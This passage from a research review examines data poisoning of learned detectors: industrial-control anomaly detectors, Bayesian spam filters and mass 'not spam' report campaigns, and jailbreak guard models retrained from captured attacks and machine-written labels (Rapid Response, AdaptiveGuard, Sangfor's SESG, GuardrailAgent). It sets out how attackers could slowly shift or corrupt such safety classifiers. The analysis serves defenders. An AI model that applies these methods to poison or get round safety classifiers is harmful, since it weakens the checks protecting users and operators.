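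*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cast doubt on that conclusion a year later. The researchers poisoned detectors for most of seven SWaT attacks, all from the original ten. Their simpler method worked on all seven when the detector examined very short stretches of data, and on six with longer stretches. Two cases used the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in 2020, but one or two poisoned samples were now enough.

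The researchers had changed several things at once. They recreated the attacks by altering normal training data, because the recordings did not show the true sensor values during an attack. They left out three attacks on other kinds of sensor, including two in which the false reading was off by more than twenty times the normal range. They also changed the network's output layer and began each retraining from a fully trained model. It is impossible to tell which change mattered most. The reversal shows that a failed attack proves little, since the 2020 result meant only that two search methods had found no poison that worked in one set-up.

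Some of the later results are still good news for defenders. The table gives the number of poisoned samples that Kravchik and colleagues' simpler method needed for three of the attacks. They retrained the detector after each sample, so this is also the number of poisoned updates each attack took.

| Time steps the detector examines together | False high level, third-stage tank | False high level, first tank | False low level, first tank |
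|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 11 | 35 |
| 30 | 15 | 19 | 32 |

Examining longer stretches made the attacker's work much harder and reduced accuracy only slightly. Detectors that examined 10 to 40 steps had average F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.83 over all the SWaT attacks, compared with 0.85 for a detector that examined single steps. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped, and it could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. In a test on artificial signals, two detectors ran side by side, one examining 2 steps and the other 22, and either could raise the alarm. The larger of two test attacks needed 8 poisoned samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against the pair.

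### Why the plants were harder to poison

Kravchik and Shabtai's main explanation is that physical laws link a plant's readings. If a tank's level rises, the inflow must exceed the outflow, and the pumps and valves must be set to allow this. An attacker who falsifies only the level contradicts the other readings, and to accept this the detector would have to unlearn a relationship that every unpoisoned example confirms. Attacks within a sensor's normal range were easier to hide than attacks beyond it, probably because the detector had already learned to produce such values at other times.

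This explanation is convincing, but it is little reassurance to people who run moderation filters, because the writer of a post controls every word and can keep the words consistent with each other. The nearest equivalents to independent sensors are facts the writer does not fully control, such as the age of the account or how other users respond.

They also suggest that their networks resisted poisoning because, with so few parameters, any change large enough to hide an attack also spoiled the results on normal data. The other experiments don't support this. The PCA detector describes normal traffic with only 216 numbers (four directions across 54 links), and Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned it easily. Among the autoencoders, those that examined longer stretches of data had more parameters and were harder to poison. A better explanation may be that each decision these autoencoders make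 depends on more readings, and the attacker's false data must fit all of them.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tested poisoning on a standard simulation of a chemical plant with twenty automatic controllers. When the attacker falsified a reading, the controllers responded and changed other readings, which could expose the attack or shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train two extra models to predict these reactions and leave the plant time to recover between doses of poison. All four of their attacks then succeeded, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Three raised no alarm, and the fourth raised one only just before the plant shut down. The plant's reactions made poisoning more work but did not prevent it, at least for an attacker with an accurate simulator.

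The attacker's knowledge of the detector made a clearer difference. In 70 test configurations with artificial signals, poison designed for an autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network, a different type of neural network. But the poison reduced the second network's error by a similar amount, so using a different design may have only delayed a successful attack.

### When going slowly pays

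An attacker needs gradual poisoning only if the detector would reject a single dose large enough to succeed. Where the table shows a single sample, the attacker has no reason to go slowly. With longer stretches of data, the same attack takes dozens of small steps, because the detector rejects larger ones. With a strict enough threshold, Kravchik and colleagues found no sequence of steps that worked within their limit of 300 attempts. Stricter screening therefore first turns a sudden attack into a slow one, and an operator who tightens it only enough to stop the sudden attack may conclude too early that the problem is solved.

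For gradual poisoning to work, each accepted step must also make the next one easier to accept. This happened in the boiling frog experiment because each week's training data was filtered with the previous week's detector. If the operator had screened every week's data with the original, unpoisoned detector, the third week's chaff would have been as likely to be rejected as chaff from a sudden attack of that size. But an old detector also rejects legitimate new traffic. Some operators use a separate drift detector to flag unusual change, but attackers can target it too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on such detectors, which work differently from the malware classifiers they accompany.

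The attacker's share of the training data also matters. In many of Kravchik and colleagues' tests on artificial signals, the attacker supplied several times as much data as the small original training set contained. With unlimited time, such an attacker could make the detector accept almost anything its output layer allowed. This is consistent with the ceiling for centroid detectors, which exists because legitimate data keep pulling the centre back. An attacker who controls a sensor supplies all of its readings, but one who posts on a large platform usually supplies a small fraction of the training data and may gain much less from extra time.

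Finally, a slow attacker needs conditions to stay favourable until the attack is finished. Kravchik and colleagues expect normal changes in a plant to make old poison ineffective, and a long campaign gives a human operator more chances to notice it. If only the size of the final dose matters, a boiling frog attacker who increases the dose by 1% a week would need about 15 weeks to raise it by 16%, compared with three weeks at 5%. On the real Abilene network, traffic changed too much for the detector to stay reliable from week to week. On a network like that, the detector might have shifted with the traffic by the end of the 15 weeks.

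## Spam filters, user reports and corrupted labels

The detectors on the Abilene network and in the water plants learned only from data they had accepted. Most spam filters learn from two collections of mail, one labelled spam and the other legitimate, and many of the labels come from users. A spammer can try to influence the content of these collections, the labels, or both. In the early experiments, attackers controlled only the content, and the main effect was that filters blocked legitimate mail. Spammers who have opened or hijacked many email accounts also control labels, which they can use to push a filter towards accepting spam. Microsoft and Google have described attempts to do this.

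### From word counts to a score

A Bayesian spam filter estimates from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam, then combines the words of a new message into one score. Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) made the method popular. SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, uses a later version. Let s be the share of spam messages in the training data that contain a certain word, and h the share of legitimate messages that contain it. SpamBayes first calculates

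P = s / (s + h)

A word that is equally common in both kinds of mail gets 0.5, and a word found only in spam gets 1. One chance appearance in a spam message would therefore make a rare word look damning. To prevent this, SpamBayes moves the value towards 0.5, and moves it furthest for words it has seldom seen. With the default settings, the word's final score is

f = (0.5 + nP) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of training messages that contain the word.

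Suppose the training data hold 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "refinance" appears in 40 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.79. A spammer then sends more messages containing the word. The table shows how the score changes depending on whether the filter learns these messages as spam or as legitimate.

| Messages added to the training data | Score of "refinance" |
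|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| 30, labelled spam | 0.87 |
| 30, labelled legitimate | 0.51 |
| 60, labelled legitimate | 0.38 |

SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. After 30 mislabelled messages, "refinance" no longer counts against an email, and after 60 it counts in the email's favour.

Those 30 messages make up 1.5% of the training data, but 37.5% of the messages that contain "refinance". If the word had appeared in four spam messages and one legitimate one, three mislabelled messages would have made it neutral.

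To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores lie farthest from 0.5. A statistical test turns these scores into two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the evidence that the message is spam and one for the evidence that it is legitimate. The message's score is

(1 + evidence for spam − evidence for legitimate mail) / 2

By default, SpamBayes labels a message spam if it scores above 0.9 and legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less. It labels everything in between "unsure". Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, while others leave them in the inbox.

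### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

By 2006, people in the industry disagreed about whether spammers could corrupt these counts. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions followed commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter thought poisoning worked, while Graham and a company with a Bayesian product thought it did not. (Graham-Cumming had an interest too, as he worked on POPFile, another Bayesian filter.)

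Many of the attacks Graham-Cumming reviewed were really evasion, in which the spammer padded a message with innocent words. Random words hardly helped, and in one of his tests only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. Words common in legitimate mail worked better, and the most effective attacks used feedback about which messages had arrived.

Padding becomes poisoning when the filter trains on the padded messages. Graham-Cumming reports that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested this in 2005 and found that retraining defeated every attack they tried, even when the new training data contained poisoned messages. The likely reason, based on the formula for P, is that when the filter learns a padded message as spam, the padding words become more common in spam and their scores rise, so they work less well as padding next time. But if the same message enters the training data labeled as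 legitimate, retraining makes the padding more effective.

Graham-Cumming also invented an attack that let more spam through even though every label was correct. He sent a filter large numbers of spam messages, each with only a random eight-letter string in its body. The filter identified them as spam from their headers and, because it trained on its own classifications, added them to its spam collection. Each real spam word then appeared in a smaller share of the collection. In the example above, 9,000 such messages would lower the score of "refinance" from 0.79 to 0.29.

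The attack worked, but very inefficiently. Graham-Cumming added 341,700 one-word messages to a test on 3,417 real spam messages, and the share of spam the filter caught fell from 99.8% to about 97%. That is more than 3,000 extra messages for each spam delivered. The filter also made fewer mistakes on legitimate mail. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and suggested purging rare words or not letting the filter train on its own verdicts.

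There was already stronger evidence that spammers could make a filter block legitimate mail. In a 2004 study that Graham-Cumming describes, Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

A few months later, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) showed that a user's honest corrections could do this kind of damage. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so a spam message passed as legitimate if it repeated a thousand times a word only slightly associated with legitimate mail. When the user corrected the mistake, POPFile added a thousand appearances of that word to its spam counts. After three such corrections, it classified a short, friendly email containing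 the words "thanks", "next" and "end" as spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming proposed capping how many times POPFile could count the same word in one message.

### The SpamBayes attacks

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked a spam filter through its retraining. They imagined an organisation that trains SpamBayes on all its members' mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. The attacker can write the body of an email but has little control over its header. The filter always learns the attack emails as spam, which is realistic because anyone who read them would label them as spam.

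In the dictionary attack, each email contains a huge list of words. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. When SpamBayes trains on such an email as spam, it slightly raises the spam score of every word in the list, including the ones people use in ordinary mail.

The researchers tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total. When the attack emails used the Usenet list, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The English dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings found in real emails.

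A small number of attack emails can have a large effect because most words are rare. Take a word that appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its spam score is 0.21, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. After the filter learns 101 attack emails containing the word, 106 spam messages include it, and its score rises to 0.84. The attack raises the scores of tens of thousands of words this way at once.

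The attack was larger than the figure of 1% suggests, because its messages were so long. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. At 1%, it would have contained about three times as many. An operator might not notice the attack from the number of messages, but would almost certainly notice it from their length.

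The focused attack is more discreet and is meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack messages contain words the attacker expects to find in that email. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 other messages plus 300 attack emails. When the attacker had guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial knowledge was enough because the guessed words became much more suspicious, while the target's other words became only slightly less suspicious. The effect is large, though 20 targets are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

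Each experiment added the attack emails in a single batch, so none tested a slow drift attack. But SpamBayes's scores depend only on totals, so the order in which messages arrive makes no difference. An attacker could send five emails a week for twenty weeks and produce the same scores as with a hundred in one week, provided the organisation kept its old mail and the rest of the training data were the same.

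Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 study, was not convinced that spammers would use the new attacks. He told the SpamBayes mailing list that they closely resembled those of four years earlier and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the meantime (Mason, 2008). He also wondered how large the attack messages had to be and suggested limiting how many words the filter learned from each.

One person's experience cannot rule out such attacks, especially since the victim of a small one might just think the filter was bad. But spammers' incentives are also a reason to believe him. A spammer who persuades someone to switch off a filter does all the work, but every other spammer can then reach that inbox too. The focused attack doesn't have this problem, because its benefit goes to the person who wants a particular email to disappear.

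### How blocking legitimate mail lets spam in

Nelson and colleagues' attacks were availability attacks. They had only a marginal direct effect on how the filter classified spam, so by themselves they did not get harmful messages accepted. The researchers expected users who kept losing legitimate mail to search the spam folder or turn the filter off, and so to see more spam. They did not test this assumption on users, but it is plausible. Graham thought that, for most users, missing a legitimate email was ten times as bad as receiving a spam.

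An operator who runs a filter for many people is more likely to loosen it than to switch it off. Poisoning of this kind raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so Nelson and colleagues tested in a preliminary experiment whether higher thresholds could compensate. They trained SpamBayes on half of the poisoned mail and used the other half to choose the new thresholds. The filter then never labelled a legitimate message as spam, and it labelled only a moderate number as unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data. In an email program that leaves unsure messages in the inbox, users would have received nearly all the spam.

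The thresholds failed because the attack had also brought the scores of spam and legitimate mail closer together, and no threshold can separate messages whose scores overlap. Nelson and colleagues had more success with a defence that rejects training emails based on their measured effect on the filter, but it could not detect the focused attack.

The same thing could happen gradually on a moderated platform. If poisoning causes a few more false positives after each update, users complain and staff raise the threshold slightly. Each adjustment is a reasonable response to real complaints, but after enough adjustments the filter accepts posts it used to block. The attacker would get the result of a slow drift attack without getting any harmful example labelled as harmless.

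### When spammers supply the labels

Nelson and colleagues let the attacker's emails enter training only as spam. They noted that attack emails labelled as legitimate could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox. Their follow-up, *Misleading Learners* (2009), added an attack that had this result.

How easily an attacker can get such labels depends on who the filter learns from. Graham wanted each user to have a separate filter trained on their own mail. Anything the user deleted as spam would count as spam, and everything else as legitimate, so a spam message the user overlooked would enter the training data with the wrong label. To avoid false positives, Graham also counted each appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice, which would double the weight of such a mistake. But a spammer could not easily exploit this across millions of people, because each would have a different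 filter.

Large webmail services combine reports from all their users. Google (2007) told Gmail users that when many people marked an email as spam, its system started blocking similar emails "pretty quickly". This protects people who have never seen a particular scam, but it also lets anyone who opens an account slightly influence how the filter treats everyone else's email.

In June 2010, Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers for abusing this arrangement at Hotmail, its webmail service. The complaint, which Scarrow (2010) summarised for Microsoft in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. They allegedly moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing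 Filters*.

An anti-spam blogger at Microsoft explained in 2010 how spammers could exploit the "Not Spam" reports that trained Hotmail's filter. The filter needed many reports before it reclassified a message, so a spammer could send the message to accounts they controlled, have the account holders click "Not Spam", and then send it to everyone else. The blogger thought few spammers would put in so much manual work.

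The complaint also describes a step that no change to the filter could have prevented. According to MediaPost, an associate of the main defendant contacted Microsoft, argued that the messages were not spam, and pointed to statistics showing that users had moved them to their inboxes. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages. If the allegation is true, the false labels misled both the filter and the staff who could overrule it. An operator who uses complaints or reports to check whether a filter works should therefore ask whether the same people could have influenced both the filter and the reports.

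Based on the reported numbers, each account could also have looked ordinary. If 200,000 reports a day were spread evenly over two million accounts, each account would file one report every ten days. A cap on how much each user can contribute would hardly affect such a campaign unless the operator could tell that the accounts belonged together.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found signs of the same practice, which they call "vote gaming", at a large webmail provider. Spammers used bots to make hijacked accounts report incoming spam as "not spam", so that the computers sending it could continue for longer. The researchers grouped accounts by their behaviour in four months of voting data and identified 1.1 million potentially hijacked accounts. Their method had a false positive rate of 0.17% and was nearly ten times as effective as existing methods for finding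 hijacked accounts that send spam.

This is much better evidence of real attacks than anything in the debate over SpamBayes. It also partly answers Mason, who was looking for spam stuffed with dictionary words, whereas these spammers corrupted the labels instead. A hijacked account is especially useful for corrupting labels because its real owner may have years of normal activity. The number of accounts shows how widespread the practice may have been, but not how much extra spam it delivered.

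### What Google reported about Gmail

Bursztein, who then worked on Google's defences against abuse, gives the most explicit account from a large operator of attackers trying to move a classifier's boundary. He says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly sent Gmail mass "not spam" reports, and that Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He calls the technique model skewing and says it was the most common form of data poisoning Google observed.

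Bursztein's description shows that spammers considered the attack worth repeating, but it gives little of the information needed to judge whether the attack worked. He does not give the number of accounts or false reports, the share of the training data that came from those reports, or how much the filter changed. He also does not say whether more spam reached inboxes, or whether Google removed the reports before or after the filter had learned from them.

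Gmail's filter would also have been harder to shift than a single classifier because it combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other components. A shift in one component would not necessarily have changed the final verdict. But false reports could have affected several components at once if they all learned from the same labels.

Four large attempts in a few months are also a poor example of a slow drift attack. Google could identify them as separate events because each involved an unusual volume of reports. Counting such events would miss false reports spread evenly over a year. Bursztein's advice suggests that Google had considered slower attacks, since he recommends limiting how much a small group of users or internet addresses can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and keeping a "golden dataset" that every version must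 classify correctly.

Newer moderation systems let users influence labels in other ways. TikTok, for example, uses successful appeals as training data. An attacker could exploit such a system without lying, by posting many borderline videos and appealing only the removals that were probably mistaken. Each correction might be right, but together they would train the classifier against wrongful removals and not against missed violations. How far this would shift the classifier depends on how many corrections come from other users and how the operator weights them.

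### Reports against legitimate content

Attackers also use reports to get other people's content blocked. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and lists rivalry, revenge and covering one's tracks as motives. He shows a post from a black market where someone discusses how to use Google to take out a competitor. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores.

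The CNN campaign attacked a ranking, and Bursztein does not suggest that the ratings trained a safety classifier. False reports of abuse can get a post removed at once and, if the operator also uses them as labels, train the classifier to block similar posts. The speed that Google advertised in 2007 makes this worse, because a system that reacts to honest reports within hours will react just as fast to false ones from an organised group.

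Bursztein recommends that operators check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before penalising anyone. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it. Google had seen attackers buy fake engagement for innocent people's content, either to hide their own or to get those people punished.

Operators can also overcorrect for false reports by giving all abuse reports less weight. Honest reports of new scams then count for less, and the classifier takes longer to learn to detect those scams. An attacker who wants harmful material to get through could therefore gain by flooding the system with false reports about harmless posts, even if none of those posts are removed.

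## Jailbreak detectors updated from captured attacks and machine-made labels

Spam filters get many of their labels from users, but guard models for chatbots can't rely on user reports, because a person whose jailbreak works has no reason to report it. Developers instead collect a few examples of each new attack and use language models to write most of the training data. Outsiders have less control over the labels than Hotmail's users had, but each captured example affects training far more than one email did, and many of the labels for what is harmful come from machines.

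### From a few captured jailbreaks to thousands of examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers, who had mostly tried to build guard models that no jailbreak could beat, should also learn to repair a guard model quickly once a jailbreak has worked. In a step called proliferation, the developer gives the captured jailbreak to a language model, which describes the strategy behind it and then writes similar jailbreaks that ask for other harmful things. The developer then retrains the guard model on these variants and harmless prompts.

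The researchers tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies, with 1,000 attempted variants for each. Retraining the guard model after capturing one example per strategy cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the same strategies, which the guard model had not seen, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Writing more variants of each captured jailbreak helped a great deal. The guard model refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but this result looks somewhat better than it should because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

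The method assumes that developers can find out afterwards which jailbreaks worked. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues used another language model to judge this and treated its verdicts as correct. If both the guard model and this judge miss an attack, the developer doesn't capture it and the guard model learns nothing from it. The result could be worse if the developer took the harmless half of the training data from recent unflagged traffic, because the guard model could then learn that the attack is harmless. The source of the harmless examples therefore matters as much as how staff vet the captured attacks.

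### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people the company had invited to attack an earlier classifier. Anthropic split the prompts by date, trained on variants of the earlier half and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on some sets of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though releasing it could take days.

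In that report, Anthropic said that it *can* use proliferation, not that it regularly does. Its later announcements show that it retrains classifiers in response to reported attacks, but not how it makes the training data. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

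A few weeks later, Anthropic loosened a different classifier. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and users with harmless questions kept getting answers from a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should block, made new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

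Neither announcement gives any reason to suspect poisoning, and training data written from rules should be harder for outsiders to influence than data taken from traffic. But both show how much a routine update can change a guard model. An operator comparing a new version with the last one will find it hard to see a small unwanted shift beside a deliberate change of that size. To find it, the operator would have to separately test topics that the update was not supposed to affect.

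Outsiders supply some of the attacks that Anthropic learns from. In 2025 it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that worked across a whole domain, and hired firms to watch forums and black markets for others. In 2026 it opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Staff review these submissions, so the sender cannot simply choose the label.

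OpenAI has described a similar cycle, but more for the model that does the work than for a separate guard model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack its browser agent, which reads webpages and acts on them for the user, and then retrained the agent against the attacks that worked. The company can also feed techniques it sees outsiders using into the same process. The UK's AI Security Institute repeatedly looked for jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards, and the company strengthened the system in response. By September 2026, OpenAI was also checking a new model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

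Both companies therefore update their defences in response to attacks, and both say they can do it quickly. In these accounts, neither company reports how much of the training data comes from outsiders or how often a machine assigns the final label. Estimating the attacker's share would require both figures.

### Updating when an input looks unusual

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a kind of drift detector to decide when to update its guard model, a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers. It measures how far the prompt lies from the centre of the safe training prompts and from the centre of the unsafe ones, allowing for how much the training data vary in each direction. If the prompt is far from both, the system treats it as a possible new jailbreak and adjusts a small part of the guard model.

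Across ten types of jailbreak, the system needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best detection rate. In another test, the researchers updated one model on all ten types in turn, and it caught every held-out jailbreak of each type. Its F1 score on plainly worded prompts stayed at about 0.85.

However, every prompt in these updates was a real jailbreak that the detector had correctly flagged. In use, most flagged prompts would be ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that the detector also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day, including a thousand jailbreaks, it would flag about 35,000 ordinary prompts and 950 jailbreaks. If the detector were trained to treat all of them as harmful, it would soon block many unusual but innocent requests. If another model sorted them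 first, that model's mistakes would enter the training data.

The opposite problem is an attack that does not look unusual. Researchers at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past their own guard model. For two kinds of misinformation, written in ordinary language, AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged no examples and its guard model never adapted. For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Sangfor was comparing AdaptiveGuard with its own product, so the results call for some caution, but it makes sense that a detector that looks for unusual wording would miss harmful content written in ordinary language.

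### Sangfor's system, with a person at the start

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Sangfor's alternative, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), which has been the main way the company updates its commercial guard model since April 2026. The paper is the most detailed public account of a guard model that a company keeps retraining against live traffic.

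A round starts when the company's security staff confirm that the guard model is missing a new threat or wrongly blocking harmless inputs that resemble it. They learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They learn of new kinds of harmful content mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guard model letting through requests for help with gambling. The staff write a description of the failure and attach at least 30 examples.

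The system also searches the traffic for harmful topics that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation x into an embedding, finds the ten most similar examples in the training data, and calculates a novelty score:

s(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over those ten examples

Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction, so a conversation that closely resembles the training data scores near 0. The system also scores each training example against the rest and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. A conversation therefore counts as novel only if it is more isolated than 99% of the training examples. The system groups novel conversations by similarity and passes each group with at least 30 members to the staff, who decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise.

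After each update, the system recomputes the threshold from the enlarged training set, so that a topic the guard model has learned no longer counts as new. Suppose conversations about gambling score 0.35 when the threshold is 0.25. Once the training data include a couple of thousand gambling examples, similar conversations might score 0.08. The scores in the enlarged training set are also distributed differently, so the old threshold would no longer be their 99th percentile.

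This is sensible because staff would otherwise review the same topic again after every update. But a low score only means that the training data contain something similar, and the guard model may still misjudge the input. If a wrongly labelled batch got into the training data, inputs like it would stop looking novel. The boiling frog attack on the Abilene network exploited a related weakness.

Once the staff have confirmed a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new way of phrasing requests, such as writing them in classical Chinese, the models derive rewriting rules from the captured examples and apply them to labeled requests from Sangfor's own collection. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. If the threat is a new topic, the models write both harmful and harmless requests about it, such as harmless requests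 about how to discourage gambling, so that the guard model cannot do well by blocking the whole topic.

A second stage checks the labels and sends faulty examples back. It then runs the current guard model eight times on each remaining example. It keeps every example that the guard model got wrong at least once or classified with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. This leaves between 50% and 70% of the examples.

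Training includes easy examples because a guard model's mistakes on a new threat tend to be mostly missed harmful requests or mostly blocked harmless ones. Sangfor's original model caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, whereas on role-play prompts it blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Training only on difficult examples left the gambling detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 8.8%. Adding the right mixture of easy examples improved these to 99% and 1.5%. The current model influences only which examples the next version trains on, not how they are labelled, and this matters for a slow drift attack.

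In the last stage, the system trains a new version from the original base model on all the examples it has kept, and releases that version if it passes tests on old and new threats. If the version narrowly fails, the system trains it further, and if it fails badly, the system goes back to writing examples.

A round takes about 16 hours: two for the staff to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, five to write the examples, three to check them and six to train. Extra training brings the total to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to need between 40 and 90 hours per threat. From April to June 2026 the company faced 15 new threats, and the system closed 14. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed on it twice because the models that write the examples were weak in that language, so it went to the staff.

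The guard model also kept what it had learned. Its F1 score on misinformation about territorial sovereignty rose from 0.22 to 0.99 after the model trained on that threat, and was still 0.99 after four more updates.

Ming and colleagues chose to keep human confirmation rather than let the system start rounds by itself, because it keeps the evidence clean and "the loop hard to poison". It also takes little staff time, about 30 hours for 15 threats. Their reasoning is convincing but incomplete. An outsider can send Sangfor's customers any number of strange prompts, but a person must agree that they represent a real threat before they shape an update. Most of the labels for new jailbreak techniques also come from the company's own collection.

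Still, none of the main experiments tests how well this step resists an attacker. The staff judge one threat at a time, and they see the evidence but normally not the thousands of examples that language models derive from it. Each round adds 2,000 to 2,800 examples to training data that began with about 200,000. That is roughly 1% of the total, but it may be nearly all of the guard model's training data on the new threat. A mistake in the evidence could therefore do considerable damage within one topic while barely affecting the guard model's overall accuracy.

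### Updating without people

The system in *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to compare each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks and with summaries of jailbreak strategies. If the prompt passes, the models compare the chatbot's answer with answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. The system has no human check and does not retrain a classifier, but changing the collections changes what it blocks.

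Software adds to the collections at regular intervals, such as weekly or monthly. It searches for new public datasets of jailbreaks, chooses among them partly by popularity, and has a language model summarise new research papers. When the check on prompts misses an attack but the check on answers catches it, the prompt also becomes a candidate for the collection of known jailbreaks.

On one older chatbot, the complete system caught 93.9% of jailbreaks, and in a separate test it flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues started with empty collections and let the system learn only from its own check on answers. The share of jailbreaks it caught from the prompt alone rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. It learned fastest when attackers reused a fixed template and much more slowly when they rewrote each prompt.

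The check on answers is the weak point in this loop. Among jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the check on prompts missed 13.7%, and the check on answers caught only 15.9% of those. About five in six of the missed attacks would therefore have added nothing to the system's collections of attacks. They would not have added false labels either, because the collections have no entries for harmless prompts. A self-labelled classifier, by contrast, would train on a missed attack as an example of something to accept.

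False entries are a separate risk because anyone can publish a dataset. Popularity is a poor guarantee of quality when people can inflate it, as the campaign against CNN's app showed. A false entry would mostly make the system block more harmless prompts, but complaints about those blocks could lead an operator to loosen it, as with a poisoned spam filter. Chang and colleagues tested prompts written to confuse the language models and prompts reworded to avoid a match, but their main experiments did not include false entries.

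### How a wrong label spreads

Self-labelling carries a more direct risk, because one wrong label can produce others. For example, a classifier might place inputs on a scale from 0 to 10 and give each new input the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. It starts with a harmless example at 0 and a harmful one at 10, so it would label a new input at 7.5 harmful. But if an input at 4 arrives first, followed by one at 6, the classifier labels the first harmless because it is closer to 0 than to 10, and the second harmless because it is closer to 4 than to 10. The nearest neighbour of the input at 7.5 is then the one at 6, so the classifier labels it harmless too.

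No single step looks odd, since each input resembles one that the classifier has already accepted. A correctly labelled harmful example at 6.5 would have broken the chain, because the input at 6 would then have been closest to that example. Captured attacks with reliable labels therefore teach the classifier about those particular attacks and, if some of them lie close to the boundary, also limit how far mistakes can spread.

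Carlini tested such a chain in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021). Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and a much larger unlabelled set, whose labels the model infers during training. Carlini added a sequence of unlabelled images that changed gradually from a correctly labelled image into a target image of a different class. The model spread the label along the sequence until it reached the target. Poisoning 0.1% of the dataset (50 images in 50,000) was enough to make the model misclassify a chosen image. More accurate learning methods were significantly more vulnerable, probably because they are better at carrying a label from one example to similar ones.

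This experiment used image classifiers, and one training set contained the whole chain. The mechanism is the same in a slow drift attack, but the links would arrive over many updates, which gives the operator a chance to correct a label before the next link arrives.

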